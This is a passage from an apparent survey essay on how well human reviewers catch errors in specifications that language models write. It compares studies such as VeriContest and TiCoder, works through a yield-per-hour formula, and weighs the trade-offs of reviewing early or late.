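Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose that 10 of 100 specifications are faulty. A lenient reviewer approves 86 of the 90 correct ones and 7 of the 10 faulty ones. A strict reviewer approves 63 correct ones and 2 faulty ones. The lenient reviewer is right 89 times and the strict one 71 times, but the lenient one lets through more than three times as many faulty specifications. When most specifications are correct, a reviewer who approves nearly everything will look reliable. Adding a second reviewer with the same bias helps little, just as adding a second model helps little if it makes the same mistakes.

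### Reviews of specifications that models wrote

Timed reviews of model-written specifications are rare. The best figures come from the construction of *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming tasks with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Experts wrote 91 of the specifications, and an AI agent wrote the other 915. At least two of six experts reviewed the code, specification and proof in each of the agent's solutions. The reviews averaged about seven minutes per task.

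The whole process uncovered 132 faulty specifications. Experts found 45 of them (34%) in the general review. A program that tested whether specifications accepted wrong outputs found 60 more, and experts found the other 27 in separate reviews of particular conditions. If seven minutes is the total per task, the general review took about 107 hours and found about 0.4 faulty specifications per hour. If each of two reviewers took seven minutes, it found about 0.2 per hour.

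The yield is low partly because most of the specifications were good. About 13% were faulty, so even a reviewer who spent seven minutes per task and caught every error would find only about 1.1 per hour. Yield alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer is careless or the documents contain few errors.

One fault was in the specification for a task about tomato and cheese slices. The program should return two numbers if a solution exists and an empty list otherwise. The specification required a solution to exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but it did not require the program to return two numbers whenever a solution existed, so an empty list was always acceptable. The two reviewers disagreed at first, then replaced "if" with "if and only if".

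Such disagreements were common among the faults in the separate reviews. Of 13 faulty postconditions, both reviewers initially flagged only 3, and one reviewer alone flagged the other 10. Each reviewer flagged 8 on average, and the other reviewer also flagged 3 of those, so the overlap method gives an estimated catch rate of about 38% per reviewer. Two independent reviewers with that rate would both miss about 39% of the faults. For preconditions, both reviewers flagged only 1 of 14 faults. The samples are small, and some of the faults may have been unusually hard to find because the general review had already missed them. But the results suggest that approval by two experts is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem.

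The expert in the Lean study by Wang and colleagues did better, finding 12 of the 14 known specification errors, or 86%. The share would be 60% by the overlap estimate. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the review took. In a separate check, two experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed automatic tests and found errors in 10, all of which allowed inputs that the task excluded. The experts agreed on all 20 specifications they both read, including 2 faulty ones.

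Several other studies come close to measuring how many errors reviewers find, but each lacks something essential. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 students rate specifications from 1 to 5, which measures perceived quality. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) timed seven students writing specifications, not reviewing them. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed structured descriptions of behaviour that models had derived from food-safety law. They raised possible problems in 64 of their 105 comments, but the total number of problems wasn't known, so we can't tell how many they missed.

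There may be no timed study of people looking for errors in monitors or reward functions. The closest evidence on rewards is the first experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, in which people chose the better of two rewards rather than looking for errors in one.

### The results side by side

Where a row gives two figures, they are for the two methods in the order named. Yields are per person-hour.

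| Artefact | Reviewers | Study | Share found | Yield | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requirements, usual method and perspectives | 14 NASA developers, alone | Basili and colleagues | 25% and 32% | Not reported | 1996 |
| General requirements, perspectives | 30 students, alone | Regnell and colleagues | 25% | 2.7 | 2000 |
| Industrial requirements, checklist and tester's perspective | Engineers on one project | Berling and Runeson | Unknown | 1.2 and 1.9 | 2003 |
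| Design models, checklist and perspectives | 18 practitioners, in threes | Laitenberger and colleagues | 43% and 58% | 0.45 and 1.07 | 1999 |
| Temporal logic, three answers | 62 people, alone | *STL* | 45% of judgements right | Not reported | 2023 |
| Temporal logic, two answers | 55 people, alone | *STL* | 65% of judgements right | Not reported | 2024 |
| Model-written Verus specifications | Six experts, at least two per task | Xie and colleagues | At most 34% | 0.2–0.4 | 2026 |
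| Model-written Lean specifications | One expert | Wang and colleagues | At most 86% | Not reported | 2026 |

The rows can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The temporal-logic figures are shares of correct judgements, including correct approvals, rather than shares of errors found. In the two studies of model-written specifications, the total includes only known errors, so the true share found may be lower. A team of three will usually find more errors than one person, but it also uses three people's time. Error density varies widely too. The cash-machine document has 29 planted errors in 17 pages, while about seven in eight of the Verus specifications had no known error, so a much lower yield for Verus doesn't mean its reviewers were worse.

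## How to find more errors per hour of human review

A project with ten hours of reviewers' time has to decide which documents to spend them on. Suppose a document contains *N* errors, a reviewer finds each one with probability *p*, automatic checks would catch a share *m* of them anyway, and the review takes *h* person-hours. Counting only errors that the machines would have missed,

yield = *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) / *h*

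The table applies this formula to an imaginary project. All of its numbers are inventions.

| What people review | *N* | *p* | *m* | *h* | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement text | 12 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Raw formulas | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| The same formulas, shown as examples of behaviour | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The monitor's variable table | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.68 |

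The requirement text contains the most errors, but reviewers find the most errors per hour in the variable table, which matches names such as `airspeed` to sensors, because checking it takes only an hour. One pass through the table, the examples and the text takes ten hours and finds about nine errors. Two passes through the raw formulas also take ten hours but find about 2.6.

The best order of review changes as reviewers find errors. After the first hour, 30% of the table's errors remain, so a second hour there would yield about 0.50, less than an hour on the requirement text. Reviewers also tend to find the easy errors first, which lowers *p*. If *p* halves, the second hour yields 0.25.

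Some errors do more harm than others, so a project can multiply each yield by a weight *w* for the average harm. If an error in the requirement text does three times as much harm as one in the variable table, the text ranks first with a weighted yield of 2.16. Errors that make a specification too permissive usually deserve a higher weight than errors that make it too strict, because false alarms tend to reveal the strict ones.

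The formula assumes that people and machines find errors independently. Suppose reviewers of the raw formulas find 40% of the errors that machines also catch but only 20% of the others. The average *p* is still 0.3, but the yield falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

Researchers have measured some of these inputs, but rarely all of them for the same document. Experiments with planted errors give *N* and *p* for requirement texts, and some also give *h*. For formulas, most studies measured how often people judge a specification correctly, which is not the same as *p*. The Verus benchmark by Xie and colleagues gives a lower limit for *m*, because a program found 60 of the 132 known faulty specifications after experts had missed them in a general review. Nobody seems to have measured these inputs for variable tables, and *w* is usually a guess.

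### Tests that separate likely readings

The invented example assumes that people find twice as many errors when they judge behaviour instead of formulas. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on a similar idea. Only the user can confirm a specification, so a tool should get as many correct specifications as possible from each question it asks.

Suppose a user wants to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, which drops both. Asking the user which result they want shows what they meant without making them read a formula. A list without duplicates wouldn't help, because both interpretations leave it unchanged. Lahiri therefore wants tools to aim their tests at likely ambiguities, where different models would write programs that behave differently.

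*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik, Lahiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool called TiCoder. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and first shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly, so a large share of them is eliminated whatever the user answers.

In the experiment, 15 programmers looked for a correct program among five suggestions, at most one of which was right. Each programmer did one task with only the suggestions, one where they first accepted or rejected the outputs of two tests, and one where they supplied the outputs themselves. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

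| | Suggestions only | Accept or reject a shown output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Correct judgements per hour | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but none of the differences in time are. The experiment is evidence that tests raise *p* and that answering them doesn't add much to *h*. But the setup was favourable, because Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that were certain to eliminate one or two wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer left to compare. The tasks were also short functions, and participants judged programs rather than specifications.

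A larger test used a simulated user who answered every question correctly. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4's first choice was correct 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, so a reviewer with many specifications to check may do better by answering one question about each than five about a few.

Lahiri considers the choice of questions an open problem. Ideally, a tool would rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent. TiCoder approximates this by comparing many candidate programs, which takes a lot of computation for larger pieces of software.

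Automatic checks should come before human review, because asking the user about something a machine could have found wastes their time. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists share. Experts had labelled it "strong", but it only requires every element of the result to occur in both lists, so an empty result always satisfies it. An automatic check found the fault by replacing the correct outputs in a set of tests with wrong ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the specification rejected.

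### Smaller pieces and fewer questions

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, apply the same idea to temporal logic. Their system, ARTEMIS, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the requirement into pieces and offers several readings of each in structured English, such as NASA's FRETish, which fixed rules can turn into logic.
2. The user confirms that the pieces together contain everything in the sentence.
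3. For each piece, the system shows short traces, and the user accepts or rejects them.
4. Each answer eliminates the readings that disagree with it, ideally about half of those left.

Under one requirement, an aircraft's software must "latch an autopilot pullup" when the sensors exceed their limits. ARTEMIS finds nine readings of this phrase, such as "immediately", "at the next step" and "eventually". The traces for this phrase show only whether the pull-up is on, so the user can ignore the sensors and the autopilot's other conditions. In the published example, three answers identify the intended reading, while an earlier method that compares readings in pairs could need eight.

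Across 218 real requirements, none needed more than 11 traces, compared with up to 93 for the earlier method. On average, the earlier method needed 1.74 times as many traces. This saving was smaller because many requirements had only a few candidates. Structured English also helped the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ARTEMIS produced at least one plausible formula in ten attempts for 1.57 times as many requirements as the best competing method.

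In this experiment, a program, not a person, accepted or rejected each trace by consulting an expert's formula. The results show how many questions a user would face, but not how long each would take or how often people would answer correctly. One wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. If a user has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and the errors are independent, all 11 answers will be right only 57% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

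Smaller pieces can also help people who read formulas directly. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024), in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, formalized the description of a widely used standard for connecting parts of a chip. The three resulting formulas averaged 434 symbols. The reviewer checked small translations that software then combined, so nobody had to read a whole formula. For the largest part of the standard, the reviewer checked 96 small translations and corrected 18 formulas, which averaged 3% of the full formula's length. The paper gives no review times, so the gain in errors found per hour is unknown.

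### Questions with two answers

*Requirements analysis* is Amazon's own account of a feature in its programming tool Kiro. The feature turns possible faults in a requirement into questions with two answers. A language model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations with the same meaning. If nearly all agree, Kiro accepts the majority version. If a few readings dominate, it asks the user to choose between the top two. If the translations vary widely, it treats the requirement as too unclear to formalize.

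For example, "remove the record" could mean deleting the record or hiding it but keeping it available for audits. Kiro also asks about conflicting rules, situations that no rule covers, and surprising behaviour that the rules allow or forbid.

Such questions probably take less time than reading formulas, but the account gives no figures for errors found or time spent. The method also depends on disagreement between translations. All six models that Councilman and colleagues tried read their copying instruction in the same unintended way, so a tool that asks only when its translations differ would not have asked about it.

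Some questions will also waste time. According to Kiro, its logic often lacks facts that everyone in a field takes for granted, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. The solver then reports problems in situations that can't occur. If 15 of 20 questions are about such situations, the other five must be useful enough to justify the time spent on all 20.

### Formal text that reads like English

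Another approach is to make the formal text itself readable. Councilman and colleagues' system, Astrogator, has the user confirm a query such as this one:

`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

This query is for all files ending in ".war". It names the machine for each path, which removes the ambiguity of the copying instruction. The language works for a narrow field, where somebody can build the vocabulary by hand. Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and didn't test whether users understand them.

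Engineers at GE Aerospace built a translator for people who don't know formal logic. As Meng, Lorch and colleagues, in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, explain, the engineer first clarifies the requirement in a chat with a language model. The model then writes the formula, and fixed rules turn it back into bracketed English. For example, the "if" part of one formula becomes:

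"((command line is normal mode) and (command handle is down))"

The rules preserve the formula's meaning, which a model's smoother paraphrase might not. Accurate English can still be hard to check. Of 19 requirements for an aircraft's landing gear, the system translated nine correctly, eight with a single fault and two wrongly. All ten faulty translations involved durations. One requirement applied when a door stayed closed for more than seven seconds, so the formula needed a condition for each of the next eight steps. The model left out the seventh and wrote the eighth twice. To notice the error, a reader would have to count the repeated "next"s, but an example in which the doors open briefly at the seventh second would show the difference.

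Even a translation that Meng and colleagues scored as perfect seems to be faulty. The requirement was that, in normal mode, the gear may extend or retract only when the three doors are open. For extension, the formula has this form:

G(¬Extend U (Normal ∧ DoorsOpen))

This formula forces the doors to keep opening forever, because U requires its second part to happen eventually. It also forbids extending the gear outside normal mode, which the requirement doesn't restrict. Both errors are easy to miss when the formula is written in English as "the gear does not extend until normal mode is on and the doors are open."

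Meng and colleagues evaluated only the automatic steps, and the person who ran the test knew temporal logic, so the study can't show how well non-experts would do. In the 2023 robot-game experiment, replacing symbols with English words did not make people significantly more accurate, so readability alone may not help much.

### Approval by habit and steering

When review questions are easy to answer, reviewers can easily approve what they are reviewing without thinking. In *From Law to Gherkin*, people reviewed structured descriptions that models had written from food-safety law. Across 120 ratings, they judged the description mostly or fully complete in 94%, clear in all, and a large time saver in 92%. Yet they raised possible problems in more than half of their comments. High ratings may therefore show that reviewers found the process pleasant without showing that they caught the errors.

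The first answer Kiro offers always keeps the requirement as it is, so a user who picks it every time changes nothing, although the project's records will show that somebody answered every question. Putting the answers in random order would make this habit easier to detect. Kiro also lets a language model answer instead of the user. That saves time, but the model has no more information about what the user wants than the translator had.

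Showing people an answer can also influence how they judge it. One of the TiCoder tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Every participant who was shown this answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply their own wrote 3. Some of those who agreed would probably have made the same mistake on their own, and might have accepted 3 if the tool had shown it.

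In another task, though, the tool wrongly treated "Hello_world" as containing only lowercase letters, and everyone who saw this rejected it. Showing people an answer probably steers them most on edge cases, where they have no ready answer of their own. Asking them to supply the output avoids this, but then only 64% of their judgements were correct, compared with 84% when they were shown an answer. A compromise is to hide the answer only for edge cases, or to occasionally show a deliberately wrong one and count how often people approve it.

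### Examples that miss the error

A reviewer can judge every example correctly and still miss an error that the examples don't expose. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025), GPT-5 wrote two examples for the requirement that only students can be enrolled in courses. The specification should allow the first, in which a student is enrolled in a course, and forbid the second, in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled in two courses.

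The specification "no professor is enrolled in a course" passes both tests, but it wrongly forbids a professor who is also a student from enrolling and wrongly allows someone who is neither to enroll. This was the most common mistake Cunha and Macedo's students made with this requirement, because some assumed that nobody could be both a professor and a student. A tool given this assumption could test it with one more example. Their collection contains 161 different wrong specifications for this requirement, so it is hard to choose a few examples that expose them all.

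Tools that generate examples from candidate formulas also cannot detect when every candidate is wrong. For 31 of the 218 requirements in the ARTEMIS experiment (14%), the model produced no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that the test could continue, but a real user would not have had them. Every trace the system shows separates the remaining candidates, so at least one is always left. A user could therefore answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula, without any warning.

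### Reviewing early or late

The best argument for early review is that information missing from the first document can't be recovered from later ones. Missing requirements were by far the most common problem counted at Ericsson, and only conversations with engineers supplied the start and end conditions for the aircraft engine controller.

Kiro's example of deleting a property from a rental system shows how early questions can help. The tool works backwards from a successful deletion to find what could prevent it. It finds a case the original text didn't mention, a property with active leases, and adds a rule that rejects the deletion. But an owner might prefer to transfer the leases, so asking the owner about this case is more useful than adding a rule automatically.

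A good reason to start early is that examples generated from a text can cover only cases that are in the text or that a model adds when reading it. If nobody has mentioned leases, the examples may leave them out. Kiro also argues that late fixes are expensive, but this is a weaker reason because there is only weak evidence that the cost rises much before delivery.

The best argument for late review is that people can judge concrete behaviour, and that this behaviour reflects errors from every step. The TiCoder experiment supports the first claim. The stall alarm is a good example of the second, because anyone watching the simulator could notice that it stayed on after the aircraft had recovered, without reading the formula.

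A stakeholder can also supply missing information late. Someone who sees an alarm go off in a parked aeroplane will quickly add "while flying" to the requirement. Needing stakeholders' knowledge is therefore a reason to involve them, but not necessarily early. Late review is weakest for rare behaviour, because a very rare fault will probably not appear in any demonstration, and reviewers need a solver or a careful list of cases to find it. Late review may also require a finished system, so correcting a reward can mean retraining.

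These strengths suggest that early review should use open questions, such as "What could prevent this?", because nobody has listed the missing cases yet. Late review can present specific behaviours for the stakeholder to accept or reject.

### When two reviews are better than many

Reviewing both ends can take less time than reviewing every document in between. Suppose a final review of behaviour would find a share *q* of the errors in an intermediate document. The intermediate review then adds only

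*N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *q*) / *h*

errors per hour. If *q* is 0.6, the invented yield for raw formulas falls from 0.30 to 0.12, or about one additional error in eight hours.

Astrogator is designed for two reviews. The user confirms the query at the start, and software checks the program against it. At the end, the user sees what the program assumes beyond the query, such as that a certain user account exists. Councilman and colleagues tested the software on 1,260 programs that six language models had written for 21 tasks:

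| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 277 | 70 |
| Rejected | 57 | 856 |

Of the accepted programs, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all programs. The final review could raise this, because 61 of the 70 incorrect programs that were accepted worked only under additional assumptions. If a user rejected those 61 and nothing else, 97% of the remaining programs would be correct. This is the best possible case. Nobody reviewed the assumptions in the experiment, and a user might approve them by habit.

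Another seven incorrect programs did something extra that the query hadn't forbidden. For example, some always restarted the computer, although the task was to restart it only if necessary. A user who sees "if a restart is needed, restart" at the start is unlikely to notice that it also permits restarting when no restart is needed. Watching the program run on a computer that doesn't need a restart would expose the problem.

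Two reviews are enough only if machines can check most of the steps between them and if the final behaviour is safe and easy to observe. An aircraft manufacturer can't wait for a real stall to find out whether the formula was right. A formula that many products will share also deserves its own review, since an error in it would affect all of them. And if the final behaviour is wrong, somebody still has to find the faulty step. In the chip project, software could identify the small translations that made the full formula fail on the design, so the reviewer didn't need to read everything again. This helps only when the formula fails, because if it is too permissive, the design may pass and leave the reviewer no failure to trace.
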